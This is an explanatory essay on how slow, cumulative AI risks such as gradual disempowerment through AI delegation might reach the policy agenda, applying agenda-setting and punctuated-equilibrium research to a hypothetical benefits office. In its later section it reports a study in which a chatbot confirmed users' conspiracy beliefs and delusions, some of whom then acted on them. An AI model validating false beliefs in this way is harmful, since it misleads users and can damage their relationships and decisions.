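# How slow-moving AI risks can reach the policy agenda without a crisis

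## Agendas, policy windows and slow-moving AI risks

Some risks from artificial intelligence build up slowly. People, firms and governments gradually hand decisions and work to AI systems (AI delegation), and harm accumulates in many places, with no single moment when it becomes visible. Governments struggle to act on these slow-moving AI risks because officials can give serious attention to only a few issues at once. Political scientists call those issues the policy agenda. Agenda-setting is the process by which issues get onto the agenda or stay off it.

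Suppose an office that decides housing benefit claims buys an AI system to draft its decisions. In the first year, a caseworker checks every draft against the file. The drafts are mostly right, so by the third year caseworkers check one in ten. When experienced staff retire, the manager leaves their posts empty, and new recruits learn to operate the system rather than to work out entitlements from the rules. After ten years, nobody in the office can decide a difficult claim unaided. No single retirement caused claimants immediate harm, but the office can no longer tell when the system is wrong. If a software update introduces an error, the office will pass it on to claimants as fast as it processes their claims.

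### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to whole societies. They think a steady increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous in itself, even if no AI system ever sought power. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden loss of control, in which a powerful system outmanoeuvres the people in charge of it.

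Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because they depend on people, and not simply because they are well designed. People influence these institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also just by being necessary. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and it needs police officers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order. Firms make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. Even harmful ideologies have been limited, because ideas that ruin the community holding them tend to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

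If AI systems do the work instead of people, the state depends less on its citizens. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and so has less need for its citizens' taxes or consent. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that taxes AI profits to move gradually in the same direction.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and stop, partly because a firm that keeps close human oversight falls behind competitors that give their AI systems more authority. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, as the housing office did when it changed what it taught its recruits. This makes the handover more necessary when it comes. Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to displaced workers, the workers come to depend on a government that no longer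 needs them.

These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives and on historical parallels. Their most extreme conclusion, that people might eventually struggle to meet basic needs, requires AI to become a better substitute for people in almost every role. Earlier automation took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may compete for those other tasks too, and much of the disagreement is about whether they are right. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies another assumption they share, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The housing office example requires neither assumption, only one system that is good at one task and a manager with a budget to meet.

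Two statistics give a baseline for how much economies still depend on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data cited by Kulveit and colleagues. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century, according to data from the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that people had delegated only a small amount of economic decision-making to automated systems, mainly in product recommendation, trading and logistics.

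These percentages measure human participation, though, and capture delegation only indirectly. Neither would change noticeably if every housing office in the country lost the ability to check its own decisions. Kulveit and colleagues proposed more direct measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. They also warned that an economy could look healthy on traditional measures, with fast growth and new technology, while people lost influence over it.

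### How a condition becomes a problem

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published a study of how subjects reach the agenda of the US federal government. He defined the agenda as the subjects to which officials are "paying some serious attention at any given time" (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*). His account is known as the multiple streams framework. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) cites a count of 311 substantial applications of the framework between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries.

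Kingdon described three processes, which he called streams, that run at the same time and largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that government ought to deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and what officials take to be the national mood. Kingdon rejected the view that officials identify a problem, staff then work out the options and a minister picks the best one.

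Plenty of bad conditions never become problems in this sense. Kingdon found three ways in which they do.

- **Indicators** are regular measurements that show a condition getting better or worse, such as an unemployment rate. For the housing office, a useful indicator would be the share of AI decisions that a trained caseworker overturns on a second look.
- **Feedback** comes from programmes already in operation, through evaluations, for example. An audit of the housing office might find that staff approve every draft they see.
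- **Focusing events** are disasters and crises that force a subject on everyone's attention.

Indicators and feedback are often too weak to put a problem on the agenda by themselves. Kingdon thought that problems usually "need a little push", and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists the kinds of push he meant: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Slow-moving AI risks have a further handicap, because an indicator cannot rise unless somebody collects it. The housing office stopped producing its own evidence when its caseworkers stopped checking.

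The policy stream moves slowly. Kingdon described a "policy primeval soup" in which researchers, legislative staff, officials and lobbyists try out proposals on each other and alter them. The proposals that survive are technically workable, fit the specialists' values, are affordable and have some chance of winning over elected politicians. Attention shifts between subjects much faster, so solutions often have to exist before anyone in power asks for them. Cairney and Zahariadis conclude from Kingdon, counterintuitively, that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution is available.

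That is a problem for gradual disempowerment in its full form, because Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets and progressive taxes on AI revenue, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value it sacrifices. The housing office is a much easier case because a legislator could require it to keep a minimum number of caseworkers who regularly decide claims without the system, and officials could estimate the cost in an afternoon.

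How an AI risk is framed may affect whether it reaches the policy agenda. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Schiff of public attention to AI on social media and the agenda of the US Congress. Public discussion of AI's economic side led congressional attention, but discussion of its ethics did not, although policymakers themselves were paying more attention to ethical debates. If this finding from one study of one legislature holds more widely, public concern about lost jobs is more likely to draw lawmakers' attention than concern that public offices can no longer check their own decisions. Signé also reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues that large technology companies now act in all three streams at once by drawing attention to some AI issues over others, offering their own products as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research.

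### Policy windows and the people who use them

Change becomes likely when the streams meet, meaning that officials see a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and the politics allow it. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window and the joining of the streams "coupling". Windows are short, and Cairney and Zahariadis note that most close before anyone uses them, because attention moves on or the proposal is not ready.

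Coupling depends on what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, advocates who put their own time, money or reputation into a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. They may be legislators, leaders of interest groups, officials or academics. For the housing office, an entrepreneur might be a union official who had drafted the minimum-staffing rule years earlier and proposed it the week an auditor's report reached the newspapers.

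Many subjects reach the agenda but fail when it is time for a decision. Signé describes a later refinement by Herweg and colleagues, who split coupling into two stages. In the agenda window, policy entrepreneurs join a problem to a proposal. In the decision window, they need a majority for that proposal, and vetoes and party numbers start to matter.

### What a focusing event requires

Disasters have an advantage in opening policy windows, and Kingdon wrote that they could "bowl over" whatever else was on the agenda. But he used the term focusing event loosely. In 1997 the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it more tightly so that researchers could measure such events. He called them *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. Under his definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote in full, such an event is sudden and relatively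 rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of harm, to a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

DeLeo and colleagues used the definition to test whether COVID-19 was a focusing event, as many commentators had assumed. The same test is easy to apply to the housing office and similar slow-moving AI risks.

| Part of the definition | COVID-19, according to DeLeo and colleagues | A slow-moving AI risk |
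|---|---|---|
| Sudden | No. Weeks passed between the first reports from China and known community spread in the US | No. Skills leave an office one retirement at a time |
| Relatively rare | Yes | No. Delegation is routine and happens in many places at once |
| Harmful, or reveals possible harm | Yes | In part. Harm is possible, but no event reveals it |
| Harm falls on a definable area or community | No. The pandemic was global | Rarely. A single faulty system may hurt one group, but the general loss of checking ability has no particular victims |
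| Policymakers and the public learn at the same time | No. Health officials knew first | No. Staff know first, and the public may learn years later |

A slow-moving AI risk is therefore neither sudden nor rare, and people do not discover it at the same time. It usually has no identifiable group of victims, and it meets the condition about harm only if someone makes the possible harm visible.

COVID-19 also failed most of the test, but it dominated politics. DeLeo and colleagues compared its effect on the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* with that of earlier outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola, using quarterly data from 1995 to 2020, and found it far larger in both. They explain this by placing indicators and events on a continuum. When case counts climb within weeks, people treat the outbreak as a single event rather than a statistic. Slow AI harms are at the other end of the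 continuum, where DeLeo and colleagues place the avian influenza outbreak of the 2000s. Human cases accumulated slowly over several years, but policymakers still revisited emergency organisation and vaccine liability laws. So a slowly rising indicator can reach the agenda, though in this case policymakers prepared for a pandemic and mostly left the sources of the risk alone.

A sudden event can change the agenda without leading to reform. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the disasters and accidents he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda. Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, but DeLeo and colleagues judged that they funded relief and testing without changing the institutions that might prevent another pandemic.

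A crisis may still come at the end of a slow process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a buildup of smaller disruptions that weakens society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. That event would probably meet Birkland's definition. But there is good reason not to rely on it, because it would come after the caseworkers had gone, when the knowledge needed for a remedy was hardest to recover.

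Two other bodies of research bear on the delay. Punctuated equilibrium theory describes long periods of stable policy and sudden bursts of change, and work on creeping crises studies threats that develop over years while attention to them comes and goes. Together with Kingdon's framework, they leave open whether a slow-moving AI risk can reach the policy agenda without a crisis, and which AI failures could lead to structural reform, meaning a change in who may delegate what to AI and who answers for the result. After a failure at the housing office, for example, a repair would correct the faulty calculation and repay the claimants, while structural reform would require the office to keep people who can decide a claim themselves.

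## Why attention to a growing problem comes late and in bursts

Governments rarely respond to a growing problem in proportion to its growth. They tend to do little for years and then make large changes all at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained this pattern in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They called their explanation punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

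### Policy images and policy monopolies

Officials have limited attention and usually receive more information than they can use. Interest groups, agencies and researchers all press it on them, because anyone who stays silent lets competitors make their case unopposed. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) gives the example of Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. American policymakers had plenty of signs that something was wrong there, but they treated the matter as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

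Since presidents and legislators can follow only a few subjects, they leave the rest to specialists in the responsible agency, the committee that oversees it and the industry concerned. Baumgartner and Jones say that such a group has a policy monopoly when it controls the decisions on a subject and outsiders accept its understanding of that subject, or "policy image". Jones and Baumgartner (2005) add in *The Politics of Attention* that these groups filter out information that does not fit the image. For example, when the aim was to grow more food, those in charge of pesticide policy ignored the environmental effects.

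Pesticides are the standard example of a policy monopoly that collapsed. For the first half of the twentieth century, the American press treated them as a marvel of modern technology, and the federal government supported their liberal use. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, split the original data on press coverage at 1957. An average of 93% of articles were favourable before that year, and 29% afterwards. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which many people credit with turning opinion, came out in 1962, five years after the press changed its tone.

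Policy monopolies can break when their opponents promote a different image of the issue or take it to another institution (venue shifting). Each newcomer who pays attention gives others a reason to look, so change can speed up once it starts. In the housing benefit office, the managers, the software supplier and the finance ministry might all see the AI system as an efficiency programme. A claimants' group would need people to see it instead as the reason nobody can check a decision.

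### Friction and sudden correction

If nothing hindered its response, a government would make small changes when conditions changed a little and large changes when they changed a lot. Jones and Baumgartner use the word friction for the obstacles that prevent this. Officials have to bargain their way to an agreement, carry it out and pay for information. Friction can also be cognitive, when people do not know that they have a decision to make. This is probably the main obstacle at the housing office, where nobody proposed to give up the ability to decide claims by hand.

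Officials also tend to follow one indicator and neglect others, which Jones and Baumgartner call "indicator lock". A housing minister who watches only how long claims take will see the AI system as a success. The problems that nobody watches get worse until officials can no longer ignore them and have to make up for years of neglect all at once.

The correction can also overshoot. Opponents can block a modest proposal, but when a large change looks likely, some of them may join in and push for more. Jones and Baumgartner therefore expect the same institution to respond too little to most signals and too much to a few.

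### The test on budgets

Jones and Baumgartner tested this account on government spending because budgets give comparable figures for every subject in every year. If officials weighed many separate pieces of information and adjusted each budget in proportion, the yearly percentage changes should form a normal distribution, with many moderate changes and very few large ones.

Most changes in US federal spending between 1947 and 2003 clustered in a tall, narrow peak near zero. There were fewer moderate changes than in a bell curve, and far more huge increases and deep cuts. Statisticians call this shape fat-tailed, because the two ends of the graph, where the extreme cases lie, are called its tails.

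Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in a set of figures comes from rare, extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If half of 100 budget lines rose by 10% and the other half fell by 10%, the kurtosis would be 1, because no line moved further than the others. If 99 lines stayed the same and one doubled, it would be about 98.

Epp and Baumgartner measured a kurtosis of 467.76 across 3,831 yearly changes in 66 categories of US spending from 1947 to 2012. A few extreme years can inflate that number, so they also used L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to outliers. It was 0.621, compared with 0.123 for a normal distribution. Researchers still disagree about the best way to measure fat tails, as Workman and Thomas (2024) describe, but these budget changes are far from normally distributed by both measures.

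Jones, Baumgartner and others reported the same pattern in the budgets of many Western democracies, under both presidential and parliamentary systems and at different levels of government, in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009). Their claim that the changes follow a particular mathematical curve, a power function, is less secure. Jones later co-wrote a paper warning about how researchers test for such curves, *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020).

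Large budget changes often do not last. Epp and Baumgartner followed the top and bottom tenth of all changes, 726 in total, and found that 279 (38%) had reversed by at least half after four years. Disaster relief had more of these temporary changes than any other category, because Congress raised spending after a catastrophe and lowered it when the emergency passed. Space spending also fell after the Moon landings but stayed above its level before the Apollo programme. Removing the nine categories with the most temporary changes lowered L-kurtosis only to 0.56, so short-lived emergency spending does not explain the fat tails. But because many large changes reverse, a burst of money after a crisis is poor evidence of structural reform.

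### A worked example

Jones and Baumgartner also built a computer simulation to see whether friction alone could produce bursts. In each period, the simulated government receives a random signal about the state of the world and adds it to whatever it left unanswered earlier. If the total passes a threshold, the government responds in full. Otherwise, it responds only in part and carries the rest over to the next period.

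Jones and Baumgartner ran the simulation for a million periods with signals drawn from a normal distribution. With a high threshold, they reported a kurtosis of 370.89 for the responses, compared with 2.998 for the signals. When they removed the friction, the kurtosis of the responses fell to 3. Even the high-friction version had thinner tails than real budgets. They attributed the difference to what they had left out of the simulation, including the way attention to an issue attracts more attention.

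The table illustrates the same logic with invented numbers. Suppose the harm from the housing office's lost skills grows by 2 units a year, and the government acts when the gap between the harm and its response reaches 10 units.

| Case | What officials count | When they respond |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | All the harm so far | Year 5, when the gap reaches 10 |
| Accident in year 2 | All the harm so far, including 6 extra units from the accident | Year 2, when the gap reaches 10 (2 + 2 + 6) |
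| Partial repairs | All the harm so far, less the repairs they make each year to 40% of the new harm | Year 9, when the gap, growing by 1.2 a year, reaches 10.8 |
| Yearly comparison | Only the change since last year | Never, because the change is always 2 |

The steady-growth case optimistically assumes that somebody measures the total every year and that the threshold doesn't change. A government that met both conditions would still let harm build up for five years, but it could act without a crisis.

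In the accident case, officials have to connect the accident with the harm that came before it. If they treat it as a one-off, they see 6 units and do nothing. Those 6 units are less than two-thirds of the threshold, so the accident brings the response forward by three years only because 4 units had already built up. The same accident in year 1 would have left the gap at 8, below the threshold.

The case assumes that officials repair part of each year's damage but leave its cause alone, which delays the full response from year 5 to year 9. At the housing office, this might mean hiring a few temporary caseworkers whenever complaints rose. The repairs help claimants, but they also keep the gap too small to make anyone reconsider the system.

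Officials who compare each year only with the one before treat last year's level as normal and don't carry earlier changes forward. Even the accident would not prompt them to act, since the change that year would be 8. A manager who compares the share of drafts that caseworkers check with last year's share could overlook a decline for a decade, because each drop would look small.

All four cases assume that harm only grows. In Jones and Baumgartner's simulation, the signals can also turn favourable, so pressure sometimes disappears by itself. A government that expects a problem to pass may be right about many problems, which is one reason the habit persists.

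### Creeping crises

Crisis management researchers have described a similar pattern. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places. Precursor events foreshadow it, political and public attention to it varies, and authorities do too little about it. The paper's examples include antibiotic resistance, climate change and the accumulation of personal data by companies and governments.

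Boin and colleagues distinguish how much damage a threat could do from how much attention it gets. Dutch experts had warned for years about the growing threat of organised crime, but politicians had not made it a priority. In September 2019 a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a crown witness against a gang leader, outside his home in Amsterdam. By the next day politicians were calling for a broad campaign against organised crime.

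Boin and colleagues place creeping crises among other kinds using an earlier typology by 't Hart and Boin, based on how quickly a crisis begins and ends. The housing office examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type | Onset | Closure | How it might look at the housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-burning | Fast | Fast | The system fails for two days, and staff clear the backlog within a week |
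| Long-shadow | Fast | Slow | A faulty update stops thousands of payments overnight, and court cases last for years |
| Cathartic | Slow | Fast | Errors build up for years, then a minister withdraws the system and repays the claimants |
| Slow-burning, or creeping | Slow | Slow | Staff lose the ability to decide claims, and no event ends the problem |

Most slow-moving AI risks belong in the last row, although an exposed scandal could move one into the cathartic row. The difference matters for reform because a minister who withdraws one system and repays its victims may end the crisis while other offices keep losing skills.

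Boin and colleagues suggest several reasons why authorities might see a creeping crisis and still not act on it. Treating a symptom can make attention fade while the cause remains, as the repairs do in the worked example. Politicians who raise an old problem risk being asked why they did not raise it earlier. People may also depend on whatever produces the threat, as they do with cheap antibiotics, and prefer to live with the occasional damage. This last reason applies strongly to AI delegation. For example, a housing office that has lost its experienced caseworkers cannot switch off its AI system without stopping payments.

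The article proposes a research programme and does not test these reasons. Its definition also makes them harder to test, because a threat qualifies as a creeping crisis only if authorities have handled it insufficiently. This excludes slow threats that officials dealt with in time, along with the evidence of what those officials did right.

### Long crises and fading attention

DeLeo and colleagues proposed a more testable approach after finding that COVID-19 did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They sort crises by how fast the indicators accumulate and how long the effects last, and they expect different politics in each of the four combinations.

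SARS built up quickly in 2003 and ended within months, so it drew attention but left little time for learning. The small Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s built up slowly and ended soon, and American policymakers mostly ignored them. COVID-19 built up quickly and lasted. It opened several policy windows, and Congress could correct its earlier work, as it did when small businesses complained about the rules of an emergency loan programme. Avian influenza built up slowly and lasted for years.

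AI delegation belongs in the same category as avian influenza, for which DeLeo and colleagues expect preparation rather than prevention. For the housing office, that would mean making a backup plan for system failures and leaving the staffing policy unchanged. DeLeo and colleagues add that a problem can change position quickly when its indicators start to rise.

DeLeo and colleagues also cite research by O'Donovan (2017) that policy windows open when experience of similar events builds up, and that a single event tends not to open one. If this also holds for AI, several modest failures in different offices could matter more than one bad failure, provided someone treats them as the same problem. However, the evidence for the typology comes from infectious diseases, and health agencies count cases, which the housing office does not.

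Public attention may not last once it arrives. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in American public opinion. A problem exists for some time with little public interest, until a dramatic event makes people aware of it, alarmed by it and enthusiastic about solving it. People then realise what a solution would cost, and their interest declines and moves to another subject. Birkland disagrees with Downs about what remains afterwards. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. A law can outlast the public interest that produced it if legislators pass it before that interest fades.

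### Can anyone predict a burst?

These accounts explain past bursts better than they predict future ones. If a government acts in year 5, a researcher can always conclude afterwards that the problem reached the government's threshold that year. Unless researchers can measure the threshold beforehand, the friction model is consistent with almost any date of action.

Epp and Baumgartner tried to predict which years would bring unusually large changes to a spending category. Their seven-factor model covered 3,289 yearly changes and had a pseudo R-squared of 0.04, where 0 means the factors do not improve prediction at all. Large changes were about 90% less likely when the parties in the House of Representatives were furthest apart than when they were closest. Each additional agency involved in a category made a large change about 4% more likely. Neither a new president's first budget nor single-party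 control of government had a clear effect, though both might be expected to make large changes more likely.

There is also some doubt that attention causes the bursts. Epp and Baumgartner cite a British study by John and Bevan (2011) that traced large policy changes to their origins and found that about half were procedural adjustments or happened with almost no public attention. This is mildly encouraging for slow-moving AI risks, since it suggests that some policies change a great deal without a public alarm. But if so many bursts have other causes, a fat-tailed distribution of budget changes is not enough to show that attention caused the large ones.

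Jones and Baumgartner reply that asking for the date of a particular change is a mistake. A war or a scandal may trigger any one change, but they argue that triggers cannot explain the overall pattern, because many independent influences, weighed sensibly, would add up to a bell curve. The actual distribution has fat tails, meaning more very large changes than a bell curve predicts, and they conclude that these must come from how governments process information. Their claim that reliance on a single indicator produces fat tails rests on simulations, and they acknowledge that they have no theorem for it.

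They also make a testable prediction. If friction causes bursts, the distribution of policy changes should have fatter tails in institutions where decisions are harder to reach. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) tested this in the United States, and Jones and Baumgartner report strong support. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found that, within each country they studied, institutions where decisions were harder to reach had higher kurtosis, meaning fatter tails. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil* (Rey, Epp and Baumgartner, 2015) found modestly lower kurtosis after the country became a democracy and linked this to democracies' better handling of information.

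The theory's developers and their collaborators ran these tests, but the results do support a prediction about how institutions differ. Applied to AI delegation, it would mean that a legislature with many veto points will probably act later and more abruptly than a regulator that can decide alone. An advocate could use that to decide which institution to approach first, but not to predict the year in which either will act.

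## Why harm from AI delegation gives a weak signal, and what could measure it

Officials can respond to a slow harm only if someone shows it to them, and AI delegation leaves little evidence of the kind people would think to collect.

### Why so few people notice

Each step of delegation helps the person who takes it. At the housing benefit office, the manager clears the backlog, caseworkers finish on time and claimants get faster answers. None of them has a reason to complain, so the feedback Kingdon thought could alert officials would mostly be positive.

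Something similar happens with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations between members of the public and Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers. When users rated conversations, they gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to those that might leave them with false beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements and personal decisions.

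The victims are also hard to identify, partly because they may not know they were harmed. A claimant who receives the wrong payment may never find out. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories and similar ideas that Claude had confirmed. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended.

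When a single tool fails, investigators can often find the fault. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example. The health records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in testing. The housing office has no single fault like this. The supplier sold a system that mostly works, the finance ministry cut the budget, the manager left posts empty and the trainers changed the course, and each played only a small part.

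Officials who compare each year with the last will miss a steady decline, as in the worked example. Changes to the job itself can also hide the decline. Suppose AI takes over six of a caseworker's ten tasks. A survey using the original task list will show AI doing 60% of the job. If the office rewrites the job description to cover only the remaining four tasks, a survey using the new list will show AI doing none of it.

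Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowerment when people can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. The housing office is different because its staff have lost the skill they need to tell whether the system is right. Somebody has to decide which skills to protect before anyone can measure their decline.

### Each institution counts on another

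Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, says conversations about the paper often turn into what he calls a shell game. When he argues that automation could reduce people's economic power, listeners reply that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why states might come to depend less on their citizens, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he raises doubts about culture, they turn back to the economy or the government. He accepts that each reply is reasonable by itself, but objects that a falling need for people would weaken all of these systems at once, so none of them can be relied on to rescue the others.

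As a hypothetical example, suppose the housing office, an appeal tribunal and an auditor each miss 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, 0.8% get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three use similar AI systems to summarise the file, they may miss the same errors, and up to 20% could get through. Each institution would still be right to believe that the other two each catch most errors.

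Kulveit thinks that many people avoid the argument rather than reject it. Readers have offered a simpler explanation, that they heard a short summary and found it unconvincing. Some expect AI to advance too quickly for a gradual process to matter, or expect a few people to end up with most of the power. Others say they come across far more theories about AI than they can evaluate, and that most are wrong. One reader predicted that a recommendation from someone prestigious would win over many people, but better arguments only a few.

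Kulveit calls his account subjective, and anecdotes about conversations cannot show whether people are avoiding an argument or have good reasons to doubt it. Several readers asked him for detailed examples of how a particular state might change over a few years. The request seems fair, because whether institutions would fail together is a factual question that researchers could study one sector at a time. The readers' explanation also suggests that argument alone may not put the risk on the policy agenda, because officials have even less time than these readers and are unlikely to work through a complicated theory unless a number or an event prompts them.

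### What incident databases leave out

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI set up in 2020. Databases like this record specific events, such as a wrongful arrest or a crash, so the housing office would have no entry for its first ten years. If a faulty update then stopped thousands of payments, the entry would describe the update but probably not the retirements that had left nobody able to spot the fault.

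Incident counts are a weak measure of AI risk. If the number of reports doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention. The count also leaves out the many offices where no incident has happened yet.

Editors could make these databases more useful for slow-moving risks by recording whether anyone at the organisation could have caught the error. Readers would then see small failures in different offices as one problem. This would fit O'Donovan's finding that policy windows tend to open after several similar events.

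### What the US government paid attention to

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, studied which events and measurements US officials cited when they first wrote about AI policy. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) covers 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the federal government had listed as its key strategic documents on AI.

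He sorted the focusing events and indicators in them into two groups. "Traditional" ones concerned topics such as economic growth, military competition and technical progress. "Transformative" ones concerned social and ethical harm, including scandals, protests and measures of poverty or unfairness.

| | Share that were traditional | Documents with at least one traditional example | Documents with at least one transformative example |
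|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | Nearly 96% | 40 of 63 | 10 of 63 |
| Indicators | 84% | 31 of 63 | 13 of 63 |

The press had covered biased facial recognition, sexist hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes, but Schiff found very few of these incidents in the documents. He also found hardly any trace of the AI Incident Database, though this is a weak test because the database was new when his sample ended.

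Officials discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as the 59 that discussed innovation. But they usually mentioned it in introductions and mission statements, and gave ethics less space when they turned to specific policies. The problem they raised most often was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. An official who sees AI policy this way would probably treat the housing office as a success.

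The 96% figure needs some care because Schiff used a much broader definition of a focusing event than Birkland's, one that included technical advances and AI's performance in games. He also counted experts' warnings as traditional, although he found few of them. He coded every document himself, so no second reader checked his judgements. The documents came mainly from executive agencies, and members of Congress may have had other priorities.

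Schiff's later study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), which Signé's review summarised, does cover Congress. He collected 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify messages about innovation, ethics and international competition, then tested whether Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

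The table shows how many more messages Congress posted when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly number typically varies. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if public and congressional messages were unrelated.

| Subject of the messages | Congress's weekly average | Extra messages | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
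| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The table supports the difference between innovation and ethics that Signé described, but the ethics result doesn't show that the public had no influence. An extra 0.26 messages a week is about one a month, which is too few to distinguish from chance in three years of data. Schiff thinks the public might have had some influence. He also warns that the results may not be causal, since a news story could have prompted both the public and Congress to post.

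Between 2017 and 2019, ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's. Researchers and campaign groups may have influenced Congress more than the general public did, although Schiff did not test that. If so, advocates for slow-moving AI risks may be able to reach legislators without widespread public concern.

Both studies cover a period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are poor evidence of what legislators and the public care about now. Schiff notes that AI safety has since become a prominent subject of its own, with a US safety institute and international summits. This attention may not extend to delegation, because an official can worry about dangerous AI systems and never ask whether a housing office can still decide a claim without AI.

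### What an indicator of AI delegation could measure

An indicator of delegation would need to get worse as people lose the ability to check or replace an AI system. Somebody would also have to calculate it the same way each time and publish it regularly, as health agencies did with blood lead levels.

Figures on how many people use AI are the easiest to collect, but they can mislead because they don't measure how much each person uses it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old.

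Neither figure measures delegation. Hours of use could fall as delegation increases, because a caseworker who approves a draft in ten seconds spends less time with the system than one who questions the draft. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend recording whether AI helps a person with a task or replaces them, and how serious the consequences of an error would be. AI companies could estimate whether AI is helping or replacing people from their usage data. But each company sees only its own product, and it may not know whether anyone checked the answer.

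The study by Sharma and colleagues is the closest existing attempt to measure something like disempowerment on a large scale. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The ratings covered three kinds of risk:

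- **Reality distortion**, when the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgement distortion**, when the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong.
- **Action distortion**, when the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending messages to a partner exactly as the chatbot wrote them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. These figures describe the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and consider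 this a lower bound because people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. However, the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed over that period. To measure the trend reliably, Anthropic would have to repeat the December analysis on a random sample every year.

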